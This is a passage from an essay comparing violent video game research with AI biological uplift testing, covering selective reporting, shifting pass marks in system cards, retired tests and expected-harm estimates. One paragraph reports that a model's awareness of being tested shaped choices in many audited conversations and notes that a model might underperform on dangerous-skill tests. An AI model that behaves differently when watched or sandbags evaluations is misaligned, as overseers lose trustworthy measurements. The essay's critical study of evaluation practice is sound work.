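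Accurate logs can show how much people play, but they don't solve the problems of measuring aggression and recruiting typical players. For *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) obtained logs from the publishers of two violent games for 2,580 players and asked the players three times over six weeks how often they had felt angry. An increase in a player's usual playing time had almost no effect on later anger. But the uncertainty was considerable. At the upper end of the confidence interval, about 1.6 extra hours a day of one of the games, Apex Legends, would raise anger by half a point on a seven-point scale. The study measured anger with a single question, and fewer than 3% of the players invited for either game agreed to take part.

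### Two readings of the same Czech teenagers

A second reanalysis concerns a longitudinal study, *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2024), which surveyed 3,010 Czech adolescents up to four times, six months apart. The adolescents named the games they played most, and the researchers used independent ratings to score how violent those games were.

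The team separated differences between people from changes within each person. A between-person association means that teenagers who play violent games more are generally more aggressive. A harsh home could easily produce this by increasing both gaming and aggression. A within-person effect means that a teenager is more aggressive than usual after a period of playing violent games more than usual. A home that was equally harsh throughout cannot explain that change, so within-person effects are better evidence of a cause. Something else that changed at the same time could still be responsible.

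Lacko and colleagues found the association when comparing different people, but found no significant within-person effect of violent games on later aggression or empathy. They concluded that the games were not an important cause of either.

Teng and Bushman disputed this in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). They objected to the measures, the amount of missing data and the complexity of the statistical model, among other things, and reanalysed the public data with a simpler model. They reported a strong positive association between violent gaming and aggression across teenagers, but individual teenagers tended to be less aggressive after playing violent games more than usual. Playing more than usual also predicted a later fall in cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what other people feel.

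A negative effect is the opposite of what the general aggression model predicts. According to their critics' summary, Teng and Bushman explain the result by arguing that the study surveyed teenagers partway through a long process, after most of the harm had already happened. On this account, the harm would appear as a lasting difference between people, not as a change during the survey.

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied in June with *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. They reran their analysis with different measures of violent gaming, different treatments of missing data and simpler models. Some results changed with the measure of gaming, and the team acknowledged that their findings were not fully robust to that choice. None of the versions consistently supported the general aggression model. The fall in empathy disappeared when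 they held the effects constant over time, as Teng and Bushman's own criteria seemed to require, or when they accounted for aggression at the start of the study.

They also reported apparent errors in the reanalysis. One participant had played games with violence scores of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's data listed an average of 4. Across all participants, the listed averages correlated at only about .88 with the correct ones. Teng and Bushman had not published the code that calculated the listed averages, so Lacko's team could not find the cause.

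Despite the argument over methods, neither team found that teenagers became more aggressive after playing more violent games than usual. Both found that players of more violent games were more aggressive on average, and they disagree mostly about whether earlier harm caused that difference. It could have, but these data provide no direct evidence that it did. Lacko's team add that if harm had built up over years, the pattern should differ between older and younger teenagers, and neither analysis found such a difference in the effects of games. The test is imperfect, because only 1,052 of the original participants remained by the last survey and the older ones were more likely to drop out.

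### What preregistration settled

Przybylski and Weinstein preregistered their analysis, which showed that they had not picked a null result from among many analyses. Their null result is therefore much harder to dismiss than one from a study without preregistration.

Przybylski and Weinstein announced in advance that they would adjust for general aggression, but that did not settle whether they should have. The answer depends on whether aggression mainly leads teenagers to violent games or mainly results from them, which is part of what the two camps disagree about.

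For choices like these, researchers can report the result under every reasonable option, as Lacko's team tried to do. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the choice and, if so, which assumption it requires. A team that reanalyses public data already knows the published result, but it can still have coders rate the violence of the games before anyone connects those ratings to aggression, and it can publish its code.

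Neither method helps if a theory can fit any result. Lacko and colleagues criticize the general aggression model for this, because its supporters have taken positive effects as confirmation and offered explanations for null and negative ones. The criticism is fair for long-term effects, because the model includes no prediction of how large they should be or at what age they should appear. Its prediction for short experiments, that aggression should rise soon after play, is much easier to test.

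The two camps could agree on such a test in advance. After his reanalysis, Hilgard announced he was preparing a registered replication with Douglas Gentile, a psychologist at Iowa State University who has often worked with Anderson. Hilgard said he would have a lot to reconsider if they found an effect. Because both men would have approved the game, the measure and the analysis beforehand, neither could easily have blamed the method for an unwelcome result. No report of the replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

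## Selective reporting in tests of AI models

Journals largely decide which studies of violent games reach readers. The company that made an AI model has much of that power over tests of the model. It chooses the tests, decides what result would be worrying, and publishes its findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. It also decides whether to release the model.

This changes which results are likely to go unreported. A psychologist who finds that violent games have no effect may struggle to publish, but a developer that finds no uplift can more easily justify releasing its model. Small samples may even help the developer, because they rarely produce significant differences.

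A developer might also welcome alarming results because they make its model sound powerful. Safety groups and critics might prefer alarming results because they attract money and attention, while journals and news outlets might prefer surprising ones. All of these are hypotheses with little evidence behind them. There are perhaps a dozen trials of biological uplift, and they use different tasks and models, so funnel plots and similar methods are of little use for detecting selective reporting.

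Individual cases don't fit the simplest versions of these hypotheses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A developer that published only reassuring findings would not have done this. The headline is much more dramatic than the change in the estimate, although one headline is weak evidence about the news in general. Some critics who might be expected to prefer alarming findings have agreed with Anthropic's more reassuring conclusions.

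### OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons

In January 2024 OpenAI published an early uplift trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 for tasks related to creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of 10 for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, and that none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

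The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a significant result by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, corrects for this by dividing the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons, so each of ten comparisons would need a p-value below .005. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If a model improves scores by half a standard deviation, a trial with 25 people in each of two groups has about a 41% chance of detecting the improvement at the .05 threshold, but only about a 13% chance at .005.

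OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, argued that the correction for multiple comparisons was inappropriate and that the results were worrying. He had a point, because a false alarm about a model usually does less harm than a false reassurance.

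The dispute would have been easier to settle if OpenAI had publicly named total accuracy as its main outcome before the trial, since a single main outcome needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who picks total accuracy after seeing the results makes the same mistake as a psychologist who picks a convenient noise score. Even if the correction was right, the lack of a significant difference was weak evidence that GPT-4 gave no uplift.

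OpenAI published numbers that others can dispute. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 Maverick mentions an uplift trial but gives no results. The results may have been reassuring, but nobody outside Meta can check. The omission matters more than usual because anyone can download this model and remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot take back the copies.

### A pass mark that moved

Anthropic has repeatedly run a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience write a protocol for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders look for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Nobody carries out the protocol, so the trial measures planning but not laboratory work.

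Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had preregistered two thresholds, and that it would treat crossing either one as an important signal. The first was people with the model scoring more than twice as high as people without it, and the second was their protocols averaging fewer than 4.5 critical failures. They scored 1.97 times as high and averaged 5.8 failures. Anthropic called both thresholds very cautious, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless, and said it might change them.

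When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it lowered the mark for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 after consulting experts. It argued that the new mark better represented the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. Its account of the trial no longer included a mark for the ratio of scores. Anthropic later gave another model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. The *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that people using it averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old mark but fell well short of the new one.

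| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) | Mark in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 days | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | fewer than 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 days | 6.6 | fewer than 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 days | 4.3 | fewer than 1.8 |

There is a good case for the new mark, because a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. Anthropic also announced the change, with its reasons, two months before it published the results for Mythos Preview. But the change resembles flexible analysis, because it came after a near miss and made the mark harder to reach. In its account of the April trial, Anthropic gave only the new mark, though reporting the result against both would have taken one more sentence. A reader would have to find an older card to learn that the company had once said such a result would be an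 important signal.

The change probably didn't affect any safeguards. By April, Anthropic was using the trial as evidence about known biological weapons, and it was already applying its safeguards against such weapons to Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model from general release for a different reason, the model's skill at hacking.

Another weakness of both marks is that they depend on an average. Suppose three of 12 participants write flawless protocols and the other nine make six critical failures each. The average is 4.5, well above the mark of 1.8, yet a quarter of the group has written a protocol that might work, and an attacker needs only one. In the actual trial, the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and ten of the 12 had at least four. Anthropic published these details, which are more informative than the average.

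Twelve people had Mythos Preview, ten had Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, but with groups this small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about one standard deviation in each direction, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures.

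Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Everyone had 16 hours to work, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the later groups over three. The Opus 4.6 group seems to be the February group, since their averages match. It did worse than the group that used the older Opus 4.5, which might be due to the shorter period, the particular participants or chance. Anthropic notes the difference in time, but doesn't explain in its account of the trial how it assigned people to groups or why the Opus 4.5 average changed from 5.8 to 5.6.

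Most of these criticisms are possible only because Anthropic disclosed so much. It published the group sizes, the grading scales for its experts, its thresholds and several results that exceeded them. For example, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' 22%. For automated tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of a model. This is also selective reporting, but Anthropic discloses it, and it errs on the side of caution.

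### Retired tests and reworded thresholds

Anthropic has also stopped using some tests. In February, Opus 4.6 became its first model to pass the lower threshold on each of six short computational biology tasks. It also scored 60% on a set of creative biology questions. People with biology PhDs had averaged 14% on a subset of them. In April Anthropic left out both tests. It said that it had new concerns about how the first was specified and scored, and that it had replaced the second with expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It also left out tests that Opus 4.5 had already "saturated", meaning that higher scores would reveal little.

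Each of these reasons may be sound, and Anthropic said the tests had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments. But a developer that retires every test its models pass will eventually have only tests that they fail. It could then truthfully report each year that its newest model had failed all the remaining tests. Anthropic has not gone that far, since it kept several tests that its models had passed. A permanent public list of retired tests, with the final scores and the reasons for dropping them, would make it easy to check whether a developer was mainly retiring tests that its models passed.

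A bigger change concerned a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Under the April wording of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a model would cross it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that under "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help by making people more productive in general. It said it had not meant this and would probably revise the wording.

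In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. By September, a model had to be able to substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's definitions had changed from simple statements to more detailed ones.

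Anthropic was right to admit the problem with the old wording. Taken literally, the threshold would have applied to almost any useful research tool, so it couldn't have distinguished dangerous models from the rest. The new definition is clearer about what the company fears. It is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it after learning what its models could do. The change may be justified, but readers need to know what the result would have been under the old definition.

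### Outside reviews and the newest system cards

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it did not list the virus-protocol trial among its tests. The company said it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 depended heavily on experts who tried the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, which is 3 on the scale, but the third gave it 0. Replacing one of the first two with someone who agreed with the third would lower the chemists' median from 3 to 0.

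Anthropic also published a less reassuring result. It asked five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of the two teams with plant disease specialists from those of the three teams without them. Anthropic agreed with the organization that ran the exercise that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, which counts against the claim that the model can't replace specialists. But it maintained that specialists kept a modest edge because they spotted technical problems that the model missed. Five teams are too few to settle the matter, and because no team worked without the model, the exercise couldn't show how much the model had helped.

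Outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but thought the decision depended too much on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that human participants had received two to ten times the model's resources. Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, although it had arranged outside reviews of some other risks.

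The reviewers' agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's conclusion follows from what it published, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic left out nothing important. METR (2026) saw unpublished material when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the automation of research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim that this risk was very low.

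The newest cards continue the move towards expert judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, Anthropic concluded that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not cross CB-2. It reached the same conclusion in November about Claude Mythos 5.2. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

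These figures suggest the model is very useful, but they are guesses about what people would have achieved without it. The virus-protocol trial measured this directly, if imprecisely, by including people who had only the internet. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but asked what higher number would have led Anthropic to decide that it did. He also doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

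Another critic, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found a gap in a different part of the same card. Anthropic reported that the model's awareness that it was being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of the conversations it audited, but said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit didn't concern uplift, but this information would also matter in tests of uplift, since a model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills might perform worse than it could.

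### Registries, reporting standards and outside access

A public registry of planned trials would help with several of these problems. Before recruiting anyone, a developer would record the model, the number of participants, the main outcome and the result it would consider worrying. Readers could then see if the developer had changed that threshold or never reported the trial. Leading medical journals have required this kind of registration since 2005. Academic researchers can already preregister AI trials on general registries, as Hong's team did for the laboratory trial in Boston, but no registry specifically for developers' tests seems to exist as of December 2026.

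The nearest thing to a registry may be the collection of published test results behind Evaluation Cards, a project for which EvalEval accepts and records corrections. Readers can use it to see that a number has changed, but not that a company ran a test and never mentioned it. A registry would also have limits, because a developer can run an automated test privately in an afternoon and register it only if the result looks good. Trials with dozens of biologists are much harder to hide.

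Reporting standards address the quality of what developers publish, but a developer could follow one perfectly for every test it reports while leaving out others. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for describing tests of chemical and biological risk, which developers can use as a checklist. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed (2025) and two co-authors used STREAM to compare reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that developers who share details only with selected organizations miss out on advice from other experts, especially when those organizations have little time for testing. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, so it would not have applied to the virus-protocol trial.

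Only someone with access to unpublished results can check for omissions, and the terms of that access affect how much readers can trust the findings. METR took no payment when it tested the ability of Mythos 5.2 to do AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. SecureBio, which tests models before release, has published reports separately from developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Separate publication gives readers more reason to trust that the developer hasn't softened the findings. But an evaluator who wants to test the next model still has a reason not to offend the company that controls access to it.

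Developers also have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help an attacker. Anthropic tests its models for nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration but does not publish the results. The agency gives even Anthropic only general measures and guidance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for major AI developers, suggests a compromise for biological tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). It recommends publishing the research question, main findings and limitations, sharing detailed methods and threat scenarios with trusted organizations, and keeping specific model weaknesses private. But the forum adds that the right level of disclosure for many of these items, including the main findings, may depend on the results.

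That exception is reasonable on security grounds, but it creates publication bias. If developers publish reassuring results in full and share alarming ones only with trusted organizations, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Developers could reduce the bias by committing in advance to publish a short summary whatever they find, including the number of participants, the threshold and whether the model reached it. Attackers would learn little from the summary beyond which models are most capable, and trusted reviewers could check the details.

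## From effect size to expected harm

Even if researchers published every result and all were accurate, readers still wouldn't know how much harm to expect. A correlation of .2 between violent games and noise blasts can't be converted into a number of injuries, and neither can Zhang and colleagues' finding that AI models made novices roughly four times as accurate on biology questions. Harm also depends on how many people try to hurt someone, how often they succeed and what happens when they do.

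### Attempts, success and damage

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths amounts to 10 expected deaths, although the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

Suppose 50 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, 2% of them succeed, and each success kills 100 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, and a chatbot that doubles the chance of success adds another 100. If only one person a decade attempts it, the same doubling adds an average of one death every five years. An uplift trial would give the same result in both cases.

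*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed version of this formula. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and it estimates a separate chance of success for each step of an attack. It also points out that developers' capability thresholds concern a source of risk, not the risk itself.

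Each kind of study provides evidence about a different part of the formula:

| Factor | Research on violent media | Research on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Experiments and surveys, mostly on mild aggression | Experiments on persuasion, users' conversations |
| Chance of success | Almost none | Benchmarks, uplift trials |
| Damage per success | Records of past crimes | Past attacks, simulations, expert judgement |

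A model could change all three factors at once. If each rose by half, expected harm would more than triple, and a study of only one factor would miss most of the increase.

Expected harm also depends on whose abilities improve. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that one person or a very small group will deliberately start an epidemic, with separate estimates for biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. Righetti then considered AI models that enabled another 10% of the science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. In this scenario, the number of people capable of an attack rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. One reason is that most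 of the newly capable people belonged to groups that Righetti thought were less likely than the biologists to attempt an attack.

In this estimate, expected deaths rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90% interval for the second figure ran from 1,200 to 305,000. The interval is so wide partly because nobody can measure some of the inputs. For example, Righetti assumed that without help from AI, about three in every 100 million of the graduates would try to make such a virus in a given year. No experiment can check that number, and it affects the result as much as the success rate does.

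### Comparisons with smoking and aspirin

Researchers on violent media rarely made estimates of this kind and more often argued about whether their correlations were large. In 2001 Bushman and Anderson published a chart that put the correlation between media violence and aggression at about .3, just below that for smoking and lung cancer (about .4) and well above that for calcium intake and bone mass (about .1). They asked why people who accepted the other links doubted this one. Cliff (2026), in *Smoke and mirrors*, traces later versions of the smoking comparison to this chart, including a 2009 statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics that the link between media violence and aggression was nearly as strong as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

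Cliff argues that Bushman and Anderson chose their figures selectively. They took their figure for media violence from a 1994 meta-analysis of television and antisocial behaviour, although they had found only .19 in their own 2001 meta-analysis of violent games. For homework and achievement they used .10, the figure for social studies, although the same source gave .22 for mathematics.

Critics also object that the outcomes are not comparable. Cliff notes that doctors diagnose lung cancer consistently, whereas researchers have measured aggression by noise blasts, hot sauce served to a stranger and pins stuck in a voodoo doll. Ferguson (2009) similarly argues in *An Effect Size Primer* that a small effect on deaths can matter a great deal, while an equally small effect on a poorly validated measure of behaviour may be unnoticeable in ordinary life.

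Even if both outcomes were deaths, comparing their correlations would be misleading, because the correlation between a cause and a yes-or-no outcome depends heavily on how common the outcome is in the sample. Ferguson cites an estimate that male smokers are about 23 times as likely as male non-smokers to develop lung cancer. Suppose a town has 50,000 smokers and 50,000 non-smokers, and 230 of the smokers and 10 of the non-smokers develop the disease. The correlation between smoking and lung cancer is then less than .05. If researchers instead compare the 240 patients with 240 healthy residents, the correlation is about .5, although smoking is just as dangerous. Bushman and Anderson's .4 is therefore a poor standard for judging violent media, and so is the newer estimate of .75 that Cliff prefers.

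This problem also weakens a favourite argument of Anderson's side. In their 2003 review, Anderson and colleagues pointed out that researchers stopped a trial of aspirin early because it was so clearly preventing heart attacks, even though aspirin accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in who had one. They concluded that small statistical effects can matter a great deal in practice. That is true, but aspirin's figure is small largely because few people in the trial had heart attacks. Everyone who does the noise task gets a score, so an equally small figure there means something different.

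Sceptics also have a misleading habit of squaring the correlation and saying that games explain less than 1% of the variation in aggression. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, show the problem with a game in which someone tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's correlation with the winnings is .45 and the dime's is .89. Squaring these gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much, although it is worth only twice as much.

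A better argument for taking small effects seriously is that they can add up. Anderson and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists guessed that differences in skill explained about 25% of the variation in whether a baseball batter gets a hit. The correct figure was about 0.3%. Skill hardly affects a single turn at bat, but a player has about 550 turns in a season. Similarly, almost everyone watches or plays something violent, and most people do so repeatedly. Even an effect that lasted 20 minutes could matter if, at any given time, a large part of the population had just seen some violence.

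Funder and Ozer agree that a correlation of .05 can have important consequences in the long run. But they note that some effects fade with repetition, as people get used to a stimulus, and that their argument assumes a reliable estimate. A study needs about 1,500 people for the confidence interval around a correlation of .05 to exclude zero. Even then, a minor flaw in the method could account for all of such a small effect.

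A large audience magnifies any error in the estimated effect as well as the effect itself. Suppose a survey suggests that violent games cause one extra fight a year for every 1,000 players. With 50 million players, that would be 50,000 extra fights a year. But if violent homes explain the whole association, the games cause no extra fights, and the estimate is too high by 50,000.

### Similar results and opposite conclusions

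Two meta-analyses of longitudinal studies show that effect size alone settles little. In *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (2018), Prescott, Sargent and Hull pooled results for more than 17,000 young people followed for between three months and four years. The standardized coefficient, or beta, was about .11, and about .08 with further controls. It measures how much later aggression differs between people who were equally aggressive at the start but differ in violent gaming. In Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018), Hull said that violent gaming was clearly associated with later physical aggression.

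Two years later, Drummond and colleagues obtained their .059 from many of the same studies. They concluded that the research did not support a meaningful long-term effect, because the result was below their preregistered cut-off of .10.

They chose .10 because it is the conventional minimum for a "small" effect, and because they thought flaws in these studies could easily produce any smaller effect. They admitted the choice was debatable. One reviewer of their paper had argued for a cut-off of about .04, which their estimate would have met, and another for about .20, which it would not have met.

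Drummond and colleagues also wrote that their estimate reduced the variation explained by games by about 43% compared with the earlier estimate of .078. They got 43% by squaring both estimates before comparing them; without squaring, the reduction is 24%.

Their better argument is that the effect was smaller in better studies. Studies that used a standardized measure of aggression found an average effect of .026, compared with .113 for the rest. Those with independent ratings of the games' violence found an average of .028, compared with .079. Effects were also slightly smaller in studies that followed people for longer, although harm that built up over time would make them larger. These comparisons make it more likely that poor methods produced much of the association. But the team had not planned the comparisons of individual methods in advance, and studies with better measures may have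 differed in other ways.

Prescott and colleagues reported that the effect of violent games was largest among white participants and not significant among Hispanic participants. Drummond's team replied that most of the Hispanic participants came from studies in Laredo, Texas, which had used unusually good measures of aggression. This explanation seems more likely than that violent games don't affect Hispanic teenagers, but comparing studies can't rule out either one.

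Prescott's team mainly asked whether the effect was greater than zero, while Drummond's team was mainly interested in whether it reached .10, the size they considered large enough to take seriously. Neither zero nor .10 corresponds to any particular amount of harm. A parent or legislator would need to know what sort of aggression increased, in how many children, and whether the games caused it.

### How a small shift could affect rare violence

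A small average effect could, in theory, cause a large proportional increase in serious violence. Suppose aggressiveness is normally distributed and only the most aggressive person in every 100,000 commits serious violence. The threshold for serious violence is then about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. If something makes everyone slightly more aggressive, more people pass that threshold.

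Ferguson's primer gives a formula, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), for converting a correlation r from an experiment with two equal groups into the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations. The table applies it to Anderson's published estimate for experiments on violent games (.21) and to two of the lower figures that Hilgard and colleagues obtained after correcting for publication bias (.08 and .02). For comparison, the table includes a milder act, such as shoving someone, that 10,000 in every 100,000 people commit before the shift.

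| Correlation | Shift in standard deviations | People per 100,000 who commit the milder act | People per 100,000 who commit serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| .02 | 0.04 | 10,700 | 1.2 |
| .08 | 0.16 | 13,100 | 2 |
| .21 | 0.43 | 19,700 | 6 |

In this example, a correlation of .08, which sceptics might call trivial, would double the number of seriously violent people in a country of 100 million, from 1,000 to 2,000. The milder act increases by only 31%, but that means far more additional people. The dispute over whether the published average is .21 or .02 would also matter a great deal, since .21 multiplies serious violence by six and .02 by 1.2.

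But this assumes that whatever raises the average noise blast in a laboratory also makes the most dangerous people more aggressive, by the same amount and for long enough to matter. Nobody has tested that assumption. Suppose instead that the less aggressive half of the population becomes more aggressive by 0.32 standard deviations and the other half doesn't react. The average still rises by 0.16, but violence doesn't increase, because nobody in the half that reacts comes near the threshold.

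The error could also go the other way, because a null result for the average person doesn't prove safety. If only the most aggressive 1% of people react, and their aggression rises by one standard deviation, the average rises by just 0.01 standard deviations. An ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss that change, yet serious violence would become about 55 times as common.

Laboratory experiments can't distinguish these cases, because they include almost nobody from the extreme. If students were typical of the population, only about one in 360 experiments with 275 students would include anyone from this most dangerous group. Serious violence may also have causes, such as psychosis or gang feuds, that have little to do with an extreme level of an ordinary trait.

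There is some reason to doubt that the shift is the same for everyone. Anderson and colleagues reported that effects appeared larger for mild than for severe aggression, and they called for bigger longitudinal studies to estimate the effect on extreme violence. However, a smaller correlation for severe acts is weak evidence of a smaller shift, because correlations tend to shrink as outcomes become rarer. *Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality* argues that the size of an effect in the laboratory is not a reliable guide to its size elsewhere. The table is therefore useful for showing that small effects could matter, but not for estimating how much violence games cause. The same would be true of a similar table for a chatbot that made its users' attitudes slightly more hostile.

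### What 77 forecasters expected

For biological attacks, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect a measured effect to expected harm by asking people to estimate both. Before the results of the Boston laboratory trial were available, it surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

The overall median forecasts were 12% success without models and 27% with them, well above the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' median forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were closest, at 8% and 16%. All three groups expected models to help more than they did.

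The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift raised their median probability of an outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

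Most of the forecasters thought that success in the trial would correlate with the ability to make an influenza virus, so they don't seem to have doubted that it measured a relevant skill. But to cause an outbreak deliberately, someone also has to want to cause one, avoid being stopped and release something that spreads. The institute's definition also included accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which may not involve novices. And some of the people most likely to carry out an attack may already have the skills the trial tested.

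Simple arithmetic shows how these reasons could produce the forecast. Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% came from novices, whose chance of success rises fivefold, and that the other 0.2 came from accidents and skilled attackers, which the models don't affect. The new total is 5 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.7%. In another scenario, 50% of novices succeeded, a tenfold increase. The same arithmetic gives 1.2%, close to the median forecast of 1.3%. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, but their answers are consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the original risk.

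An increase of 0.4 percentage points is not negligible. If each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean 400 more expected deaths in the year, and proportionally more if the outbreaks were deadlier.

An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a larger increase. Its median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including troubleshooting as well as a top team of virologists. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because models with those abilities might also help people who are already skilled.

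### How far the forecasts count as evidence

The results of the trial make it possible to check how accurate the forecasters were. Expertise in virology doesn't seem to make someone good at predicting how novices will perform, although 17 virologists are too few to be sure. The forecasts of outbreaks also deserve some caution, because people who overestimated how much models help in a laboratory may have overestimated how much they help an attacker. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a lower median risk, 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the results.

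But a good forecast of a laboratory trial is only weak evidence of good judgement about epidemics. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second survey, after participants had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They may have converged partly because of what they learned from the trial and partly because they moved towards the group's view.

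Events are unlikely to show whose estimate was best. A 2028 without an outbreak would be almost as likely if the risk were 0.7% as if it were 0.3%. Even a century without an outbreak would favour the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1, assuming the annual risk stayed constant.

Agreement between surveys is also less reassuring than it looks. Six experts and five superforecasters gave estimates broadly similar to Righetti's, but they did so while reviewing Righetti's analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute helped to run that survey as well.

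The forecasts are still better than no estimate, because a developer that releases a model without one is making an implicit guess about the same risk. They also show where forecasters disagree, and therefore which studies might change their minds. But they summarize informed opinion about the number of attackers and the damage they would do, and can't replace measurements of either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is still no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, and lists how to collect expert estimates among the open questions.

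### Why trials cannot observe catastrophes

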